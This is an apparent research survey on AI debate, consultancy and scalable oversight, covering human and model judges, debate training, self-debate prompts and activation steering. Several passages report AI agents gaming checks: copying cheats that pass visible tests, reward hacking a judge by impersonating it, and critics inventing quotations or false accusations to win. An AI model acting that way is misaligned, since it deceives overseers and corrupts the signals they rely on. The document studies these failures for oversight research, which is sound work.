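Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents may take the record as permission and also learn from it a method that works. They can learn the method even from a rejected cheat.

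Warnings from honest agents helped more. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

The agents in these experiments shared coding work rather than debating an answer, and they could see from the record what had passed. A lone agent has no teammates to influence it, but the prompt can still lead it to cheat. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

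### The cost of compulsory opposition

Assigning an agent to oppose the others can guard against easy agreement, but that agent has to invent objections when the others are correct. *RedDebate* (2025), a system that uses debate to make models' responses safer, includes a "devil" agent that must reject other agents' responses "regardless of their accuracy or validity". If the others correctly answer 9 to the cafeteria problem, such an agent has to find fault with sound arithmetic. This can create false balance, where a settled question looks open because each side has an argument.

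Compulsory opposition also makes the existence of an objection uninformative. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and a critic who is free to agree objects to 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 20% to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.2}\approx53\%$$

If the critic agrees, the chance falls to about 3%. If the critic must always object, the chance stays at 20%, so the judge can learn only from the quality of the objection.

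In the experiments described in earlier sections, Ku and colleagues' agents were worse at recovering unstated premises when they had to defend assigned positions. In the selective-debate experiment, Llama gave up every unanimous answer, right or wrong, when asked for a reason to doubt it. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, hostile instructions sharply reduced agents' reported agreement, but few agents changed their answers.

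Yao and colleagues varied how agreeable the agents were, from a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony to a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and disagrees when warranted. In CommonsenseQA debates between two copies of Qwen3-32B, two peacemakers had the lowest accuracy, at 82.0%. The best combination of roles scored 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without roles. When Qwen debated Llama 3.3 70B, two troublemakers did best, at 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without roles. Choosing the best of 45 or 81 combinations would produce gains this small by luck. Qwen scored 85.5% without debate.

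Research on people suggests a similar problem with assigned dissent. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarises evidence that devil's advocates can struggle to argue for things they don't believe, which makes their objections less persuasive or more superficial. Their teammates may also dislike them for it. An AI system could take over the role so that no team member risks being disliked, and an earlier study by Chiang and colleagues found that an AI devil's advocate could improve a group's decisions under certain conditions. But a model has no obvious advantage over a person in finding a good objection where none exists.

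Some designers therefore don't require the opponent to disagree with everything. In *iMAD* (2025), the negative agent should "disagree when warranted" and may openly agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) keeps assigned sides but tells each agent to adopt the opponent's valid points. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives groups of people choosing a job applicant a devil's advocate that points out overlooked strengths of less popular candidates and must not make up facts.

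Another approach is to bring out disagreement that agents already have. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models agents that sometimes hide their disagreement and then come to believe the answer they stated. A discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if the rate of hiding is below

$$c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

where $\gamma$ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves and $a$ is the rate at which they come to believe what they said. With invented values of $\gamma=0.3$ and $a=0.1$, a discussion can succeed as long as agents hide less than 75% of their disagreement. If $a$ rises to 0.3, the limit falls to 50%.

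Telling agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain from discussion, and so did turning off their reasoning, because reasoning raised $a$ and made agents less likely to reconsider a minority answer. Written reasoning may therefore help a lone model resist a bad suggestion but also make an agent in a debate slower to accept good suggestions from others.

### The threats compared

| Threat | Single rationale | Debate | Strength of evidence |
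|---|---|---|---|
| False premise or stated opinion | Reasoning helps most models resist an opinion | Agents share the error, and discussion sometimes recovers part of the lost accuracy | Moderate, with mixed results; little on assigned opponents |
| Pushback | Resistance varies widely by model | Agents often give up right answers | Moderate for each style, weak for comparing them |
| Wrong or misleading participant | Not exposed unless the participant's text enters the prompt | One agent can mislead many, but a capable honest agent can help | Strong for the harm, moderate for the remedy |
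| Spread of cheating | No teammates to copy, but the prompt can still prompt cheating | Spreads quickly in shared coding work | Strong for coding, indirect for debate |
| Invented objections | Nobody has to object, so real objections may be missing | Compulsory opposition can create false balance | Limited and mostly indirect |

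## Does hearing both sides help the person or model who has to judge?

Debate can supply objections, including bad ones, but somebody still has to decide which ones matter. Suppose a councillor in the invented town reads the one-sided rationale for closing the centre to cars. The councillor has no traffic data and no time to collect any, so they can check only whether the argument makes sense. It does, even though it leaves out the ring road. Irving and colleagues proposed debate to help people in this position. Researchers have since tested whether hearing the other side helps such people, or a model acting as judge, decide more accurately.

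### One adviser as the comparison

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. The judge can often question the adviser before deciding. The experimenters assign the answer, and they deliberately assign the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, trace that term to Roger (2024), who also wanted to train the adviser to be convincing, but they left out the training, as other researchers have.

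The reader of a chain-of-thought rationale is in much the same position as the judge in open consultancy. The model picks an answer, the reader sees the reasons for it, and nobody argues for a different one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly describes a person as the judge in a consultancy when they must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

A consultant isn't an exact match for a model given a CoT prompt, because the consultant is told to persuade, while the prompt asks only for steps. The model may also use those steps to work out its answer rather than to defend one it already had, though the studies of early answers suggest that this varies a lot with the question. The gap between explaining and persuading may be small in practice, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people can rate an answer highly because it sounds right.

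Ordinary consultancy is a worse match, because most models are right more than half the time on the questions people ask them. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which the adviser argues for the right answer. Let $s$ be the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and $t$ the chance that the judge rejects a wrong one. The judge's accuracy is

$$A=q\,s+(1-q)\,t$$

A gullible judge who accepts everything has $s=1$ and $t=0$. In ordinary consultancy, where $q=0.5$, this judge scores 50%. If the adviser picks its own side and is right 90% of the time, the judge scores 90%. In an assigned-side debate between two answers, one side always argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, so the judge can't agree with both.

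A debate that brings judges to 75% accuracy would therefore easily beat ordinary consultancy but do worse than blindly trusting a good model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. To find out whether debate would help chatbot users, we should compare it with open consultancy or with accepting whatever the model says.

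### Judges who cannot see the evidence

In most of the early experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. As Julian Michael describes the design in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge answers a question about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it, and the debaters support their arguments with quotations that the judge knows are genuine.

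Using this design, Michael and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that people judged more accurately after a debate between two skilled human debaters than after consultancy. Many mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved the models' arguments by generating 16 versions of each and keeping the best. After these debates, model judges answered 76% of questions correctly and human judges 88%. Quanta Magazine reports that the model judges scored 54% without a debate. A stronger consultant, unlike stronger debaters, made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often and it was still wrong half the time.

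These results show that debate can reveal hidden evidence. A lone adviser with a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, while an opponent can quote that passage. But lacking a document is a different problem from having all the information and being unable to follow the reasoning. The second is closer to the problem people would face with a very capable AI system.

Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue over nine sets of questions covering reading, maths, logic, science and images, with either the same model or a weaker one as judge. Judges did better with debate than with ordinary consultancy on all nine sets. They also did better with debate than when answering alone if only the debaters could read the article, but not if the judge could read it too. On questions without an article, debate gave judges moderately weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over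 answering alone.

When the consultant chose its own side, judges were as likely to accept its wrong answers as its right ones. In open debate, where a second debater opposed the first one's choice, judges accepted right answers a little less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Recchia and colleagues point out that open debate still had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy.

### People as judges

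Three newer studies tested people on questions with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19. Recchia and colleagues used questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used developments in science and technology that few people know much about. The table shows how accurate participants were before and after they heard from the models:

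| Study | With one adviser | With both sides | How often the lone adviser was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | About half the time |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 55% → 69% | 55% → 73% | Three quarters of the time |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% | Half the time |

The starting figure for Recchia and colleagues is the average of the two groups. The last column helps explain why a lone adviser improved people's answers in that study but not in the other two.

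Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged several claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave a first verdict, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. The advisers could cite reference sources, which gave them information that most participants lacked.

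Debate mainly made people less likely to abandon right answers. Participants with mainstream views abandoned them in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for consultants who were right and wrong, so we can estimate how people would have done with a more reliable consultant. People finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If they had treated a more reliable consultant the same way, one that was right about 70% of the time would have matched the 70.1% from debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would have brought them to 79%. Debate's ten-point lead is therefore good evidence that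 an opponent protects people from an unreliable consultant, but it doesn't show that debate would help readers of a mostly accurate model.

People's confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score,

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is a person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and somebody who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. After hearing one adviser, people would have been better calibrated if they had all said they had no idea.

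Recchia and colleagues tested a setting closer to everyday use. Each of their 192 participants answered four questions, chosen so that a 2023 OpenAI model had answered exactly three correctly when asked directly. Participants knew the model was usually right and could question it as much as they liked. Half first read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer.

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between people who read both arguments and people who didn't, and neither group did better than the model's own 75%. But those who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. They were also less easily swayed by the model. Talking to it multiplied the odds that they gave its answer by about three, on average, compared with about five for people who hadn't read the arguments.

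The result for wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, and a planned test found that the arguments had no significant effect on how well people could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The result therefore needs to be replicated, though it agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges in open debate.

An opposing argument can be valuable even if it barely changes overall accuracy, because errors are rare. Suppose hearing both sides raises a reader's accuracy by 16 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 2 points when the model is right. If the model is right 75% of the time, the net effect is

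$$0.25\times16-0.75\times2=+2.5\text{ points}$$

If the model is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives $0.8-1.9=-1.1$ points. A hospital might still want the opposing argument if accepting a wrong treatment does far more harm than hesitating over a right one.

Participants sometimes found the model's errors without an opponent to point them out. In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, they finished with the right one. In 40 of the 72, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer in conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

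Their second study gave people more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone read an answer and a rationale from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. This group got 73% right and the others 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Nobody argued for the other answer, so the study doesn't test debate. It does show that a single rationale can still persuade readers who have time to check it online.

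The newest of the three studies, by Carro and colleagues, had 507 participants in five experiments. Each person judged only one debate, whereas in most earlier work each person judged several. Participants first chose between two statements, for example about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. They then read a debate in which two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three turns, and chose again.

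The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate was statistically significant (p = .028), while consultancy brought no improvement. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 of 92 people, so the sample in this experiment was much smaller than 507. The debate group also started well below 50%, probably by chance, and people who know little about a subject would move back towards 50% if they guessed again. The final scores after debate and consultancy differ by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6, so there may be no real difference between them.

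Another experiment partly addresses this doubt. People read a debate before discussing it in small groups, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. They had started close to 50%, so a return to average can't explain the gain, but the gain wasn't significant after a correction for multiple tests. The discussion added nothing. Having separate judges vote worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

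People in a further experiment judged a related statement that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate. The final score was about the same as on the debated statements, but the sample was too small to rule out guessing.

After a debate, confident judgements were again more often right. Among judgements made with at least 75% confidence, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judgements. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the others to an expert, though only about a quarter of judgements passed a stricter threshold of 85%.

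### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to models. These are the results when the models had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
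| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, though the drop was just short of significant, and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Gemma 3 4B, by far the smallest model in the table, ended up no better than chance.

The paper's title contrasts people, who corrected their judgements, with weaker models, which did not. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after the debate, but it was still right far more often than people were after they improved. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little to gain from the debate, and half of what they read argued for something false. People started near 50% and had more to learn. Someone choosing a judge should look at both final accuracy and the gain from debate.

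To create judges with more to learn, Carro and colleagues told some models to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Debate hardly swayed Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so these results may reflect how each model handled that conflict.

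Assigned beliefs don't always make a model a worse judge. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges the personal backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for model judges without these personas and 70.1% for the human participants.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps a model judge. They used open consultancy as the baseline. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and then defends its solution, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The debate adds a critic, which is another instance of the strong model. The critic reads the solution and chooses whether to agree with it. They first tested code and logic problems, then added maths in *When does debate help a weak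 judge?* (2026). Adding the critic changed the judge's accuracy as follows:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +10.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +10.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | +2.5 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | Maths | +5.0 points |
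| GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | Code | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Maths | +1.5 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.6 points (not significant) |

Debate helped mostly by leading the judge to reject more wrong solutions. In the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic, and rejected correct ones about as often as without one.

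In the code and logic pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument without checking it. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, GPT-OSS 20B worked through the problem itself at least 67% of the time without a critic, but at most 31% of the time with one. The analysis covered just five pairings, so the pattern is only a plausible hypothesis.

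Even a judge that checks can depend heavily on the critic. On one measure of how often it labelled solutions correctly, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because questions that fool the critic are harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging is just accepting the critic's verdict.

Rounds of argument after the critic's first response added almost nothing. In the successful code and logic pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that response reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. In the maths test with GPT-OSS, the judge did about as well with the solution alone as with the full debate. The proposer's defence had made the judge too willing to agree, and the critic only corrected for that. A solution without a defence is also closer to an ordinary chain-of-thought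 answer, so in that test debate had no advantage over what a chatbot user would normally read.

Michael objected in a comment that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the set-up is really a grader with some extra structure. This is fair if the aim is to learn how judges cope with a determined liar. But a critic who can agree is more useful to someone who just wants a more accurate verdict.

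Weak judges may also do better with less conflict. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, work through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, while two stronger tiers of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper's explanation is that weak judges can follow an agreement built in stages more easily than they can decide between two sophisticated opponents, while strong judges learn from the conflict.

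### Verdicts as a training signal

A developer can also use a judge's verdicts to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for each answer and gradually produces more of whatever earns it. If the judge accepts right answers with probability $s$ and wrong ones with probability $1-t$, then a right answer earns more than a wrong one by an average of

$$s-(1-t)=s+t-1$$

This difference equals $2A-1$ when the adviser is right exactly half the time, where $A$ is the judge's accuracy. So although ordinary consultancy is a poor guide to how well people would do with a real chatbot, it is a good test of whether a judge rewards the truth. The gullible judge scores 50%, so the difference is zero, and a model trained on that judge's verdicts would learn nothing about being right. Michael calls consultancy a stand-in for training on human feedback.

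In the figures from Rahman and colleagues, the advantage of arguing for the right answer was about 21 percentage points in consultancy. In debate, the side with the right answer won 70.1% of the time and the other side 29.9%, a difference of about 40 points. Debate therefore nearly doubled the advantage of being right, although a lone adviser that was right 90% of the time might have produced more accurate verdicts.

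A model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which that calculation treats as fixed. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using questions about stories hidden from the judge. The judge became more accurate as debaters learned to win against copies of themselves. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not improve its accuracy in the same way.

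Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used harder problems, with no information hidden from the judge. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judge verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that read the solution and argued against it. If the solver's reward was $r$, the critic received $1-r$. The researchers kept the correct answers out of both training setups and used them only to measure the results.

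The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its answers also used authoritative language and claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

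With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks themselves were close together:

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on a judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers $((74.7-72.6)/(77.3-72.6))$. Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the two-point gain. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy stays stable is safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

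The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, including those the solver had got right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them.

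Prompting the critic to be honest didn't help. In some runs, it had instructions to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack, because it was rewarded for winning and conceding meant losing. The same incentive could also lead to correct answers. A solver instructed to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instructions and solve the problems, because right answers won more often.

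A weaker judge gave the players more opportunities to cheat. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to short responses, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy seen with the stronger judge, though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With the stronger judge, a reply did not help, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found without training.

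A critic can also learn to exploit the judge while the solver's answers improve. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for the model, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. A developer who needs only the solver's answers might tolerate a dishonest critic, but one who later wanted to use the critic to help people check answers would have trained it to mislead them.

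Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned slowly, although a separate test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. This suggests that recognising a wrong solution is easier than convincing a weaker judge that it is wrong.

All of this training used maths problems, so the researchers could look up the answer and see that the judge had been fooled. They expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect on questions of value or judgement. An agent trained on councillors' verdicts about the car-free centre might learn that confident claims about shop takings win, and nobody could look up a correct answer to discover the problem.

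## Can one model argue both sides by itself?

In many of the debates described so far, both sides were copies of the same model. If one model can supply both the argument and the objection, a second agent may be unnecessary. A single reply would also avoid most of the reading that makes debate expensive. Researchers have tried to make one model argue both sides by prompting it, altering its internal activity, and training it. Reasoning models also seem to do this to some extent without being asked.

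### Asking for the other side

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, had a model argue for and against every possible answer before choosing one. The model writes one argument for accepting each answer and one for rejecting it, then ranks the answers by the strength of the arguments and returns the top one. If the question has no answer options, the model proposes some first. A prompt for the town centre might read:

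> The town could close its centre to cars, keep it open, or run a six-month trial. For each option, write the strongest argument for it and the strongest argument against it. Then rank the options by how well their arguments hold up, and recommend the best one.

In another version, the model lists what would have to be true for each answer to be right, then ranks the answers by how plausible those assumptions are. For a full closure, one assumption might be that drivers will leave their cars at home instead of using the ring road. This assumption raises the issue of displaced traffic, which was missing from the one-sided rationale.

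Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy compared both versions with chain of thought, using nine models and nine sets of tasks. At least one version beat chain of thought in 47 of the 81 combinations. This gave their method two chances to win, and in more than a dozen of the 47 only one version did. The results also varied a lot by task, as these scores for GPT-4o mini show:

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Arguing for and against |
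|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the quality of arguments (IBM-30K) | 55.8% | 51.3% | 71.7% |
| Spotting logical fallacies | 53.2% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Misconceptions, open answers (TruthfulQA) | 66.2% | 82.3% | 91.9% |
| Misconceptions, multiple choice (TruthfulQA) | 66.1% | 65.5% | 56.4% |
| Unstated facts (StrategyQA) | 77.5% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 82.5% | 82.7% | 80.3% |

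The gain on open TruthfulQA answers is doubtful because GPT-4o mini also graded them, and its score fell by nine points on the multiple-choice version. On CommonsenseQA, at least seven of the nine models did worse than with chain of thought. Most of those questions have one sensible option, so the method makes the model argue for several implausible ones.

The method's average advantage over chain of thought was about three points for the smallest models but less than one for the two largest. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that large models write convincing arguments for wrong answers, which makes the ranking harder. They propose having a weaker model write the arguments and a stronger one rank them, but they didn't test this.

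*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) uses a much shorter prompt, asking ChatGPT the title question after it has answered. In one conversation, ChatGPT had explained the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people faced with many options choose less often or are less satisfied. It described the evidence and how to avoid the effect, but left out that a large meta-analysis had found an average effect of almost zero. After the follow-up question, it brought up the controversy. In another conversation, it answered a multiple-choice question about who was most at risk of a disorder, and only when challenged pointed out that the disorder appeared to be fictional.

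If a user asked the same question about the one-sided rationale for the car-free centre, the model might well mention disabled access and deliveries, which are common objections to such schemes. Hills also recommends asking more than once. When asked about a moral choice, ChatGPT first listed familiar biases, and only after repeated questioning did it mention omission bias, the preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action.

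Hills ran each example more than ten times with consistent results, and got similar ones from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. But the examples are demonstrations without accuracy scores, and they started from flawed answers. If a model always admits it could be wrong, the admission doesn't help the user tell whether it is, just as an objection doesn't help if the critic must always object. Llama behaved similarly in the selective-debate experiment, where it gave up every unanimous answer after a similar request.

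A user can also stage a discussion within one reply:

> Write a conversation in which a transport planner, a shopkeeper and a resident who cannot walk far discuss closing the town centre to cars. Let them disagree. End with the points they settled, the points still open, and a recommendation.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, used a prompt of this type to produce training examples and didn't measure whether the prompt improves answers. One of their examples suggests that some disagreements in a staged discussion may exist only because the prompt asked for a discussion. In it, two characters look for the smallest possible sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. The first character wrongly rules out the pair 16 and 56, and the second corrects the mistake and gets the right answer, 72. When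 the same model solved the problem in a single voice, it didn't make the mistake.

### The same beliefs on both sides

The "could you be wrong?" prompt is based on research on people. In an experiment that Hills describes, Herzog and Hertwig had participants answer factual questions, consider why they might be wrong, and answer again. Combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as it did when people answered twice without that step.

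A little statistics shows why this works and where it stops working. Suppose each guess at a number has a random error of typical size $\sigma$, the random errors of two guesses have correlation $\rho$, and both guesses share a lean of size $b$ in one direction. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Considering the opposite can lower $\rho$ because the second guess then draws on different reasons. It doesn't change $b$ unless it also changes the underlying belief. Suppose a model estimates how much the closure would change shop takings, with $\sigma=4$ percentage points and $b=3$. A single guess has a typical error of 5 points. Averaging two guesses reduces this to 4.6 if $\rho=0.5$ and to 4.1 if $\rho=0$, but averaging more guesses can't bring it below 3.

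When one model writes both sides, its beliefs affect which objections it thinks of, how well it argues them and which side it declares the winner. Wan and colleagues found that a model's strong initial belief slanted its rationales. In *Argument Collapse*, even a model told to vary its arguments missed about half of the arguments that people made.

A debate among copies of one model has the same weakness, since separate prompts don't give the copies different beliefs, but it does let them write their first answers independently. In a single reply, the model writes the case for closing the centre first, so the case against may just answer it point by point. A user can avoid this by asking for the two cases in separate conversations and pasting both into a third. Giving the model facts it couldn't otherwise have, such as the school on the ring road, would probably help more.

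### Varying a model's internal concepts

Kim and Torr, who tested debates on leading questions about MSG, tried to solve the problem of shared beliefs from inside the model. Their method, MoLaCE (Mixture of Latent Concept Experts), combines several versions of the same model that lean in different directions.

They begin with pairs of prompts that differ only in their slant. One might ask for evidence supporting the view that MSG is harmful, and the other for evidence challenging it. For each pair they subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, at the last token and in a middle layer of the model, and then average the differences:

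$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\bigl(a(x)-a(x')\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs and $a(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$. The vector $v$ is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds roughly to the slant of a question. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations while the model writes pushes its answer toward one side or the other, depending on the sign of $\alpha$.

No single value of $\alpha$ suits every question, so MoLaCE uses a range from −3 to 3. Each value produces its own probabilities $p_\alpha$ for the next token $z$, and the method averages them:

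$$P(z\mid x)=\sum_{\alpha} w_\alpha(x)\,p_\alpha(z\mid x)$$

The weights $w_\alpha$ add up to one and depend on how closely the prompt aligns with $v$. In a simplified example with invented numbers, three versions with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give the word "harmful" probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The combined probability is $0.14+0.20+0.03=0.37$. The software picks a token from the combined probabilities, and every version continues from the same text.

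Accuracy depends heavily on the weights. In one test, Llama answered between 17 and 38% of questions correctly with any single value of $\alpha$, but it answered about 70% correctly with at least one of the values. Some of that 70% is luck, since Llama had several tries at each question. Giving every version equal weight produced accuracies of 13 to 39% across models and wordings, compared with 39 to 85% when the weights depended on the prompt.

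This table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly under the neutral wording and both slanted ones:

| Model and test | Model alone | MoLaCE | MoLaCE with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, TruthfulQA | 20.8 | 23.0 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 29.9 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 4.4 | 23.0 | 32.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini, MMLU | 34.0 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 43.2 | 48.7 | 53.9 |
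| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 59.0 | 49.9 | 51.9 |
| Phi-3 Mini, BoolQ | 36.1 | 47.3 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 56.2 | 78.6 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | 62.8 | 69.4 | 72.1 |

MoLaCE beat the unaltered model in eight of the nine cases and beat an ordinary debate among copies in all nine. Adding debate to MoLaCE helped in six.

Resistance to slanted wording may not explain all of this. Mistral's accuracy on neutrally worded BoolQ questions also rose, from 61.9% to 85.2%. Without MoLaCE, Phi-3 Mini scored only 46.1% on the same yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Kim and Torr graded BoolQ answers by exact match with the expected text, so MoLaCE may have helped partly by making models answer in the right format.

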